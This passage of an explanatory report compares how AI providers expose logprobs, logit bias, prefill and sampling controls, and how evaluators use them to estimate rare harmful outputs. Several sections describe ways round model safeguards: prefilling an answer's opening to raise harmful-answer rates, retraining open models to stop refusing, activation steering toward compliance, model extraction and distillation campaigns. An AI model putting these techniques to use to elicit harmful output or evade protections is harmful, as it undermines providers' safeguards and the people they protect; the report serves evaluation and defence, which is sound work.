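
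Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it hasn't released the underlying records. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and Anthropic also cites the campaigns to support export controls on chips, which it already favoured. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms in a September 8 advisory, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

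In July Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial came before the September reports and doesn't address whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers for other models. Zhipu didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October account. China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

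Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the same companies face accusations of training their models on other people's work without permission. This bears more on whether the complaint is fair than on whether the campaigns took place.

### Copying from text alone

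If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent large-scale distillation. Claude's API doesn't return them, so the alleged copiers worked from text, yet Anthropic reports more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone in about three months.

DeepSeek had already shown openly how well this can work. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained smaller open-weight models from other companies on about 800,000 written answers, most of them from its own reasoning model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead. DeepSeek got this result from text alone, although it could have used its own model's full probabilities.

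API limits also can't protect text that the API has already returned. A lab that buys old conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, gets them without sending the provider a request. Preserved thinking helps only because the reasoning in those records stays encrypted, and the lab can still use the visible answers.

The hidden reasoning seems to matter more to copiers than logprobs do, but even its value is uncertain. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's included only what a customer sees, which is the answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training.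 After further training, it led only with the largest amount of computing power tested and fell behind with less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the experiment also suggests that a copier can gain much of the teacher's ability from visible material alone.

Some defences therefore change the text itself. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh et al., 2026) studies ways to rewrite reasoning so that a student model trained on it learns less or carries a detectable mark. But the same outputs can make a model both more useful to customers and easier to imitate. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam et al., 2026) analyses this trade-off as a contest between teacher and student models.

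Hiding logprobs probably raises a copier's costs, because the student learns less from each answer. Researchers could measure how much by using an open-weight teacher, whose full probabilities are available. They would train identical students on the same prompts, giving one the text alone, others the text plus the top 5 or top 20 logprobs, and the last the whole distribution, then count how many answers each student needed to reach the same score. If the text-only student needed 10% more answers, hiding logprobs would hardly slow a campaign with thousands of accounts, but if it needed ten times as many, the copier would have to pay for far more requests and would be easier to detect. The test should include teachers that reason before answering and students that split text into different tokens than the teacher does, since both could shrink the advantage of having logprobs.

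Providers could add evidence from their own records. OpenAI has sold models with and without logprobs at the same time, so it could check whether suspected copiers preferred the models that returned logprobs and how often they requested them. No provider has published such an observation about logprobs. Anthropic has published a comparable one about safeguards, reporting that Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to models it considered less protected.

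## Google and xAI: closed models with partial exposure

Google and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, have both returned log-probabilities from closed models, whose parameters they keep secret. Neither Gemini nor Grok supports logit bias, so customers couldn't combine it with log-probabilities as the 2024 extraction attack did. Both companies have since stopped returning log-probabilities on newer models, and neither has published a reason. Google has also ended partial-turn prefill and custom sampling parameters, and has partly explained why.

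### Log-probabilities on Gemini

Google sells Gemini through a developer API and through its cloud platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). At first it strictly limited requests for logprobs. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reports that after three calls the API refused further requests with logprobs until the next day. A limit like this does little to stop someone copying the model through many accounts. At three requests each, the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 could still send 72,000 requests a day.

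In July 2025 Google officially launched logprobs on Vertex AI, for up to 20 tokens per position. Its launch post shows the uses Google expected, including classification and autocomplete. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The sample output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214 (97.9%) and "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%). The request also uses a schema to restrict the output to the three labels. On GPT-5.1, combining a schema with logprobs returned no logprobs. In a second example, an autocomplete program suggests "diversity" and "food" as endings for a sentence about the best thing about living in Toronto.

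Google also recommends logprobs for checking whether an answer is based on the documents a program has retrieved. In its test, the answer's average logprob was highest when the program had found the right documents. But an answer copied from an outdated document could score just as high.

Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs on Vertex AI while they were in preview. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the same requests began to fail in early 2026, with a message that the models didn't support logprobs. One user guessed that the models were about to leave preview.

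That summer, J_Kvt asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the lack of logprobs was a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether they would return. Someone, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this was intended, but didn't explain why or mention future models.

Gemini 4, which Google began releasing in October 2026, probably doesn't return log-probabilities, though Google's documentation doesn't settle the question. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still defines a logprobs setting with a range of 1 to 20, but doesn't name the models that accept it. Google Cloud has deleted the section on logprobs from *Content generation parameters* without comment.

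J_Kvt reports that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But since September 18, Google has limited the 2.5 models on its developer API to customers who had already used them, citing a need for capacity. New customers of that API may therefore have no Gemini model that returns logprobs.

Google's request format has no field for logit bias. The closest feature is in Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model that lets customers favour up to 1,000 terms of their own, such as product names.

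### One model, different interfaces

Even when a Gemini model supported logprobs, customers could get them only through some of Google's interfaces:

- On the developer API, a user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a day after it had worked. The error stated that logprobs were not enabled for that model.
- Google also runs an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. When Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for logprobs through it, the server rejected the field as unknown. A reply explained that Google didn't support logprobs there yet.
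- The Interactions API, which Google launched in December 2025 and now promotes for new programs, has no logprobs setting. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, noticed this when moving a program from the older generateContent interface, where the setting appeared only for cloud customers.

Replying to LossFunctionary, someone who again appeared to be Google staff wrote that Google had simplified the Interactions API by removing "candidates", so that developers get a single best answer. This is the only reason anyone has given for any of these gaps.

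A candidate is one of several complete answers to the same request. The older interface stores logprobs inside each candidate, so when Google removed candidates from the newer interface, it also removed the place where logprobs appeared. This is a plausible reason for the newer interface to lack logprobs if Google wanted to keep it simple, though Google could have put a single answer's logprobs elsewhere in the response. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 lost logprobs on the older interface as well.

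### Sampling parameters and prefill on Gemini 3 and 4

Google first discouraged custom temperatures and later disabled them. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google Cloud tells customers to remove temperature, top_p and top_k for all Gemini 3 models because the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results".

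On July 21, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore all three settings. Google announced that later generations would return an error instead. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model already returns an error for custom penalties on repeated words. Its default temperature is 1.0, so a customer who sets 0 to get repeatable answers now gets random sampling without warning.

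Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction to make answers more consistent, though the model still samples at random. The API reference still defines a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Google promises only a best effort to repeat the answer when the seed is the same.

Gemini 3 and 4 customers also can't request several answers at once. This makes it more expensive to repeat a question and count the answers as a substitute for logprobs, because Google charged for the input only once when a request returned several answers. At Gemini 3.6 Flash's prices, 20 answers of 100 tokens each about a 10,000-token document would cost about $0.03 if the customer paid for the document once. Twenty separate requests would cost about $0.32, before any discount for repeated input and not counting the model's reasoning.

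The July release also ended partial-turn prefill. The API now returns a 400 error if the last message in a request is written as the model's turn. In Google's example of such a request, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello world" and the model's turn is prefilled with "Translation:". Google recommends using structured outputs or telling the model to output only the translation instead, but gives no reason for the change.

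On October 8, Google began automatically sending developer API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so some programs may have broken without any change by their owners. Under Google's rules, programs that used prefill would have started to fail, and temperature settings would have stopped having any effect. Anthropic's customers met the equivalent limits only when they chose a newer model.

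| Models | Logprobs | Temperature, top_p and top_k | Partial-turn prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Up to 20 per position on the cloud platform | Accepted | Accepted |
| Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Returned by some previews, then refused | Accepted but discouraged | Accepted |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.6 Flash and later Gemini 3 models | No | Ignored | Error |
| Gemini 4 | Not stated, probably no | Customers must remove them | Customers must remove it |

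Gemini 4 has a replacement for one use of prefill, resuming an unfinished answer. These models can write more than a million tokens, but a single request stops much earlier, at 65,536 tokens when the API streams the answer. The API then returns a "continuation token", a code that the customer sends back with the original prompt so the model can continue its answer. Google tells customers not to add the partial answer themselves, so they can extend the model's text but can't write any of it.

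Customers can still use full-turn prefill, since Google checks only whether the conversation ends with a message from the model. But like Anthropic, Google returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form and expects customers to send it back. Gemini 3 returns an error if this "thought signature" is missing during a tool call. In ordinary chat, a request without it usually succeeds, but the model reasons less well. Google says the requirement preserves the model's reasoning between requests and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't present it as a defence against copying.

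### What Grok accepts

xAI sets out its rules in xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference for the older of its two main interfaces:

| Setting | What xAI's API does |
|---|---|
| Logit bias | Not supported |
| Logprobs, up to 8 tokens per position | Ignored from Grok 4.20 onwards |
| Temperature and top_p | Listed without exceptions |
| Frequency and presence penalties | Not supported on reasoning models |
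| Stop sequences | Not supported on reasoning models |
| Partial-turn prefill | Not stated |

xAI's handling of logprobs is harder for customers to notice than Google's, because the request succeeds and the probabilities are simply missing. For the penalties and stop sequences, Glama's *Chat Completions API (Legacy)*, a summary of xAI's documentation, describes an error on reasoning models such as Grok 4.

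xAI doesn't explain any of these limits, but there is a likely technical reason for the last two. A frequency penalty normally lowers a token's logit each time the token appears. If the count includes hidden reasoning, common words soon become almost unusable. With a penalty of only 0.1, a word that appeared 200 times in the reasoning would lose 20 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 485 million. A stop sequence ends the answer when the model writes a certain string, such as a blank line. If the string appeared in the reasoning, the model would stop before it reached the answer.

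xAI could avoid both problems by applying these settings only to the visible answer. Refusing them is simpler, and it doesn't seem to have anything to do with secrecy or misuse.

xAI's reference notes which settings fail on reasoning models, and temperature and top_p are not among them. If the reference is accurate, a company can let customers adjust sampling on a reasoning model. Google's decision to stop allowing this therefore reflects its judgment about quality, or some other aim, more than a technical necessity.

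### What the two companies' choices suggest about the reasons

The 2024 attack that showed how to steal part of a model is a poor explanation for why Google and xAI later withdrew logprobs. Google officially launched logprobs more than a year after its own researchers had helped demonstrate the attack, so fear of copying doesn't force a company to withhold them. Leaving out logit bias had also already removed most of the danger from exposing Gemini's top 20 logprobs and Grok's top 8.

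Distillation is a better candidate, since it doesn't require logit bias. The timing fits in Google's case, because the errors on Gemini 3.1 Pro began after the model's release on February 19, 2026, and Google published its report on distillation campaigns the same month. But Google hasn't linked the errors to distillation, and if it had already decided to protect its newest models, it probably wouldn't have offered logprobs on their previews. It may have changed its mind, or the previews may have inherited the setting from Gemini 2.5.

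There is even less evidence about xAI. Its API reference defines a field that returns the model's reasoning. If that field contains the full text, hiding logprobs would do little to stop others from copying the reasoning, but xAI doesn't specify how complete the text is or which models provide it.

The unreliability of logprobs after hidden reasoning doesn't explain Google's decision well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons by default, and Google requests logprobs from it in the launch example without turning the reasoning off. The Gemini 3 previews show that Google could return logprobs from its newer reasoning models too.

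Providers could also sell logprobs only to customers they know, and Google already has some of the means to do this. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, special contract terms with abuse monitoring apply to Gemini 4 Neon, and resellers can now attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person. These measures would help Google find anyone copying its models and cut off their access. Yet Google withdrew logprobs from Gemini 3 on its cloud platform too, so if copying was the concern, it didn't consider the contracts there sufficient.

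Many developers assume that Google blocked prefill to prevent misuse. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a long post on Google's forum, accepts that prefill can be misused but objects to a complete ban. It proposes keeping prefill off for free accounts, allowing it with monitoring for verified paying developers, and giving enterprise customers full control. It also suggests a separate interface for continuing texts. The post wrongly says that every competitor still offered these controls, as Anthropic's newest models had already dropped both.

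Google lets companies that it approves for defensive security work use "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4, which have looser safeguards. But in its migration guide, Google tells these customers to remove prefill and sampling parameters, like everyone else. If misuse were the only reason for the ban, Google could have made an exception for customers it already trusts with a more permissive model. This is only modest evidence against the misuse explanation, because the approval covers cybersecurity, and prefill could also help someone get instructions for a biological weapon. Google may also prefer to run the same interface for every version.

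Google has given a reason only for its restrictions on sampling parameters. That reason, answer quality, is believable, but it doesn't explain why Google relied on a warning until July 2026 and then disabled the settings. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated text took effect 12 days later, and a watermark like Anthropic's works less well at low temperatures. Google hasn't mentioned watermarking as a motive, and its advice against low temperatures predates both events.

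Neither company mentions evaluators' needs in its explanations. According to the forum post, safety researchers test models at several temperatures to find where the models' safeguards fail. Google's public documentation for Gemini 3.6 and Gemini 4 describes no exception for that work.

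## DeepSeek, Mistral and hosts of open-weight models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights secret, so limiting their APIs can help protect that secrecy. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the API. Several developers of open-weight models offer logprobs and prefill more freely than those three companies. But they also impose some of the same limits, and they can't be doing so to keep their models secret.

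### What public weights change

The 2024 extraction attack needed millions of queries to OpenAI's API to find a model's width and last layer. An open-weight model's download contains both, the width in a settings file and the last layer as one of the matrices. Anyone who runs the model can also read the logit of every token in the vocabulary for any text, including text the model didn't write.

Limiting an API also does little to protect an open-weight model's safeguards. Anyone running the model controls all the text it continues, so they can write the start of its answer. They can also retrain it to stop refusing. Rejecting prefill can stop people who lack the hardware to run a large model, but only if every host does it, because otherwise they can switch to a host that allows it.

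Providers also have little reason to protect an open-weight model from distillation. In an early guide to its reasoning model, DeepSeek told customers they could view, display and "distill" the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models.

A host still has to pay for each feature and may be liable for what its servers produce. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) advises companies that serve the public to turn on a safety check, which reviews the model's input and output, and to meet their duties on content review, model registration and AI labelling. A check like this can work alongside prefill because it can cover the whole answer, including the prefilled text.

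### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 and called them the most powerful open-source platform, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). DeepSeek's API has offered partial-turn prefill since July 2024, but the feature is still in beta and requires a separate web address. The customer marks the last message as a prefix, and the model continues it. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* gives an example in which the customer asks for a sorting program and starts the answer with the characters that open a block of Python code. A stop sequence ends the answer when the block closes, so the customer gets code without an explanation.

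DeepSeek's prefill also works when the model reasons. According to its current reference, *Chat Completions API*, the customer can supply the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's prefill, where the customer's words might not fit the model's reasoning. A closed provider would find it harder to accept customers writing its model's private reasoning.

According to the same reference, the API returns logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position, for the reasoning as well as the answer. A customer can therefore see where the model was undecided while it reasoned, which isn't possible with any current OpenAI model. A value of −9999.0 means that a token was outside the top 20, as in OpenAI's API. The reference doesn't include logit bias.

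According to DeepSeek's early guide, requesting logprobs from its reasoning model would cause an error, although its ordinary chat model returned them. DeepSeek had published the reasoning model's weights and showed customers its reasoning, so it had no secrets to protect by withholding logprobs. It probably had an engineering reason, or doubted that the numbers were useful. OpenAI's refusal to provide logprobs for its own reasoning models is therefore weaker evidence of secrecy than it first appears. DeepSeek has since added logprobs to its reasoning model, but the change log doesn't explain why.

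DeepSeek still limits other controls when the model reasons:

- Temperature has no effect. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the API accepts the setting only so that existing software keeps working.
- On V4 Pro, top_p is fixed at 0.95 if the request allows tool calls and at 1.0 otherwise.
- On the newer Flash model, the API raises any top_p below 0.95 to 0.95. In the example with tokens A, B and C, a customer who sets 0.90 to exclude C would still sometimes get C, because A and B together reach only 0.910.
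- Forcing a tool call returns an error.

Anthropic's newest models have nearly the same limits as DeepSeek's, and Google and OpenAI limit sampling in similar ways. DeepSeek can't be using its limits to protect V4 Pro's parameters, which are public. This is some of the best evidence that product design, particularly the quality of answers after long reasoning, is enough to explain such limits. The closed providers may also have other motives.

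### Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Mistral

Alibaba sells both open-weight and closed models under the name Qwen, so comparing them helps test whether a company restricts its closed models more. Qwen's *Key Concepts* lists the Max, Plus and Turbo lines as proprietary and describes a separate open-weight version. The logprobs column below is based on Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI chat*, a reference from April 2026, and the prefill column is based on the current version of Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*.

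| Models | Weights | Logprobs, up to 5 tokens per position | Partial-turn prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Closed | Not listed | Only with reasoning off, except on Qwen4-Max |
| Qwen-Plus | Closed | Dated versions only | Only with reasoning off |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (text and images) | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 open models | Open | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| Qwen3.5 open models | Open | Not listed | Only with reasoning off |

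Alibaba's list of models that support logprobs looks more like the result of uneven engineering work than a policy on secrecy. The list left out Alibaba's most capable closed line, as one would expect if the company feared copying. But it included Qwen3-VL-Plus, which is also closed, and omitted the newer open models. It also included the dated versions of Qwen-Plus but not the standard one, so a copier would only have had to change the model's name in the request.

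Alibaba returns the reasoning but not its logprobs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *DashScope API Reference*, even the closed Qwen4-Max returns its complete reasoning by default. Customers can choose to receive a summary and an encrypted copy instead. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let customers choose between the two.

Whether a model supports prefill depends on reasoning, not on whether its weights are public. In April, Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* stated that models in thinking mode didn't support prefill. The current edition lists Qwen4-Max without that condition, along with several Kimi models that Moonshot runs and Alibaba resells. One of these is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot offers only at its maximum reasoning effort. Like DeepSeek, these companies evidently found a way to combine prefill with reasoning.

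Mistral AI, a French developer of open and closed models, also lets developers mark the model's last message as a prefix to continue. Pipecat, a framework for building voice assistants, adds the mark automatically whenever a conversation ends with a message from the model, because Mistral requires it there. This requirement keeps programs from starting a prefill by accident, which could happen under Anthropic's old method because any final message in Claude's name became a prefill.

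### Serving software and other hosts

Many companies run open-weight models with vLLM, a free program that supports logprobs, logit bias and prefill. To use prefill, a developer sets `continue_final_message` to true, which leaves the last message open, and `add_generation_prompt` to false, which keeps the server from opening a new turn.

Huawei Cloud offers the same two settings in its OpenAI-style interface. Groq, a US company that hosts open-weight models on its own chips, requires no special setting. Its customers put the opening words of the reply in an assistant message. According to Groq's guide, some models do better with a line break after those words.

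### What log-probabilities cost to serve

Computing logprobs adds little to the work of generating a token. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer alone takes about 410 million multiplications per token. Turning the resulting logits into logprobs and finding the 20 largest takes perhaps a million operations.

Returning the results takes more resources. In the usual format, each alternative includes the token's text, its logprob and a list of bytes, about 60 characters in all. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of text, but with 20 alternatives per position it grows to roughly 630 kilobytes before compression. At 64,000 tokens, around the default limit for a DeepSeek answer with reasoning, it would be about 80 megabytes.

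The server also has to convert every alternative from a token number back into text. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, converts the alternatives one after another, which slows responses. NVIDIA's own serving system therefore rejects logprobs by default when it runs on SGLang. NVIDIA tells operators to allow them for a single diagnostic request and then switch them off, but gives no figure for the slowdown. Servers handle many customers' requests together in batches, so one customer's logprobs can delay other people's answers.

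Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, adds a further complication. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the draft model gives it $q_i$, the standard method accepts a proposed token with an overall probability of

$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

The large model computes logits during this check, so logprobs remain available. But the server has to keep them for several positions at once and discard those for rejected tokens.

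Logit bias can undo part of the gain in speed from using a draft model. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A, B and C the same probabilities as the large model, so the server accepts every proposal. If a customer adds a bias of 2 to C and the server applies it only to the large model, the acceptance rate falls to 0.422 + 0.155 + 0.090, or about 67%. Applying the bias to both models restores the rate to 100%, but requires extra code that must be written and maintained.

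NVIDIA's guide also describes using logprobs to investigate failed tool calls. The list of tokens that comes with the logprobs lets engineers reconstruct the model's raw output as it was before other software removed markers and separated out the tool call. This may make closed providers wary, since a provider that doesn't want customers to see those markers would have to filter the list.

These costs don't seem prohibitive, since DeepSeek returns 20 logprobs per position even for long reasoning. A provider worried only about cost could return just the logprob of the chosen token, which would cut the extra data by about 95%, or charge more for the full list. OpenAI offers neither option on GPT-6.2, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why it withholds logprobs.

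### Why hosts leave features out

Cost and low demand seem to explain many of the gaps for open-weight models. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Chat API 参考*, the Chinese reference from May 2026, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and models from Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax as well as Qwen, but lists logprobs only for certain Qwen models. A customer could therefore get 20 logprobs per position for V4 Pro from DeepSeek and none from Alibaba, though the weights are the same.

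Support for prefill also varies between hosts of the same model. Alibaba sells two versions of Kimi K2.6, one run on its own servers and one on Moonshot's, and lists prefill only for the version on Moonshot's servers. The difference must come from the serving software or from how much work each company put into supporting prefill.

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba describes a logit bias setting in these references, though both copied OpenAI's request format, which has one. Secrecy can't be the reason for leaving it out of V4 Pro or the open Qwen models, whose weights are public. Most customers probably don't ask for logit bias, especially now that structured outputs can restrict a model to fixed labels. The same may be true of Claude, Gemini and Grok customers. The lack of logit bias protected Anthropic from the 2024 attack, but that doesn't mean the company left it out for that reason.

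### What open models can tell evaluators about closed ones

Open-weight models are most useful to evaluators for testing evaluation methods. An evaluator can run a test with every logit, repeat it with only the top 20 or with text alone, and measure how much each limit reduces accuracy. Carlini and colleagues similarly tested their attack on models whose width they could look up. An evaluator can also compare a host's logprobs with those from the published weights to check that the host is running the model it advertises. With a closed model, outsiders have no published weights to compare against, so they can only look for changes over time.

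The results don't carry over so easily. Suppose that prefilling the start of an answer raises an open model's rate of harmful answers from 5% to 60%. That would be a good reason to run the same test on a closed model, but a poor basis for predicting its score. The closed model has had different refusal training, and its provider may add hidden instructions and classifiers that aren't part of any download. It may also be more capable. In the description it published with V4 Pro, DeepSeek claims only to have narrowed the gap with the leading closed models in reasoning and agent tasks. If an open model can't complete a dangerous task under any prefill, a stronger closed model therefore still might.

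## What evaluators can measure with these features

Evaluators often want to know how likely a model is to do something dangerous, even if it almost never does. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at this scale, a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers could still appear thousands of times daily. An evaluator who sees only text has to collect answers and count how often the behaviour appears. Log-probabilities can replace much of this counting, and prefill can start the answer at the point where the behaviour would begin.

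### Counting answers or reading the probability

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$. An evaluator sends the prompt $n$ times and divides the number of hits by $n$. The typical error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error $r$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of answers the evaluator needs:

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating the probability of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers, with a relative error of 10%, requires sampling about a million answers. Only about 100 of them will show the behaviour.

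A smaller test can easily miss the behaviour. After 10,000 answers, an evaluator has a 37% chance of never having seen it. Even if it doesn't appear in 30,000 answers, the evaluator can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 1 in 10,000.

If the behaviour consists of a single known token, one request is enough. The API returns a logprob of −9.21, which is the logarithm of 1 in 10,000, and the number has no sampling error. (If the model reasons first, the number applies only to the reasoning it happened to write.)

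This works only if the token is on the list that the API returns. With a limit of 20 tokens, a token this rare often won't be on the list, and the evaluator can only calculate an upper limit on its probability. If the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.02%, the missing token's probability is at most 0.02%, but it could be one in a billion. The limit on the list's length is a particular problem for safety tests, because evaluators look for tokens that safety training has made unlikely.

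### Scoring a whole string

Most behaviours take more than one token, so the evaluator adds up the logprobs along the string. For a string $x_1, \dots, x_T$ after a prompt $c$, the chain rule that *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out gives, in logarithms:

$$\ln p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Because a model usually refuses, the first token of a harmful ten-token sentence might have a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Once the sentence has begun, each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 90%. The logprobs are −6.908 for the first token and −0.105 for each of the others. They add up to −7.856, so the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 2,600. Measuring that probability by counting, again with an error of 10%, would take about 258,000 answers.

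An ordinary request doesn't return these ten logprobs, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 the model starts with a different token and the later logprobs belong to a different sentence. The evaluator needs an API that returns logprobs for supplied text, as OpenAI's did until 2023, or one that combines logprobs with prefill. With prefill, the evaluator supplies the first token and reads the logprob of the second, then supplies the first two and reads the logprob of the third, and so on. This takes ten requests, each generating one token, provided every token is among the 20 most likely.

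Few closed models allow this. OpenAI offers no prefill and Anthropic no logprobs, but Gemini 2.5 has both on Google's cloud platform.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used string scores to predict risks at a much larger scale than they had tested. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions on each. For each substance, they chose one fixed sentence that contained such instructions. Calculating the probability of that sentence after a request took a single pass through the model.

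The researchers then used the probabilities from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They converted each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, because the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. If the sentence's highest probability is 1 in 100 million among 100 requests and 1 in a million among 1,000, extending the line predicts about 1 in 32,000 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 2,400 among 100,000.

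The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. If both figures for the main method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't rely on any single forecast.

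Scoring a fixed sentence also misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counting those that contained a key word. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the check required generating at least a million answers, whereas scoring a fixed sentence would have taken 10,000 passes through the model.

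Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. An outside evaluator couldn't have scored the sentences on Claude through the public API.

### When the harmful answer isn't known in advance

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of all harmful answers to a request, whatever their wording. The researchers first showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

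To avoid drawing so many answers, they changed the model's internal activations to make it more willing to comply and sampled from this altered version. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the model and to calculate the probabilities.

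The researchers suggest that future versions might need only prefill and logits. One of their techniques shows how this could work. The altered model writes the opening of the answer and the original model continues, so the answer's probability differs from its probability under the original model only because of the opening. Suppose the original model would write a certain opening once in 10,000 answers. An evaluator prefills it 100 times, and 60 of the completed answers are harmful. The estimated probability of a harmful answer with that opening is then 0.0001 × 0.6, or 6 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 8%. Sampling without prefill and counting the harmful answers with that opening would take roughly 2.5 million answers to be as precise. The estimate is a minimum for the overall probability of harmful answers, because other openings may also lead to harm.

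This calculation needs both features. Prefill alone gives the 60%, and logprobs alone give the 1 in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model. It pauses a batch of partial answers at intervals, copies the promising ones, drops some of the rest, and reweights those that remain to keep the estimate unbiased. Continuing a copied answer through an API would require prefill. The method also needs a way to identify promising partial answers. In a test on a small story-writing model, where the toxic outcome had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling when it judged partial answers by their text alone. It was up to about twice as efficient when it used the model's internal activations in the early stages.

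A precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk in actual use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Evaluators therefore need to test many prompts, and the saving from using logprobs grows with each prompt.

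### Multiple-choice tests

Logprobs also let evaluators score multiple-choice tests of ability with only one output token per question. The evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the answer and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. Repeating the test gives the same result apart from small numerical differences.

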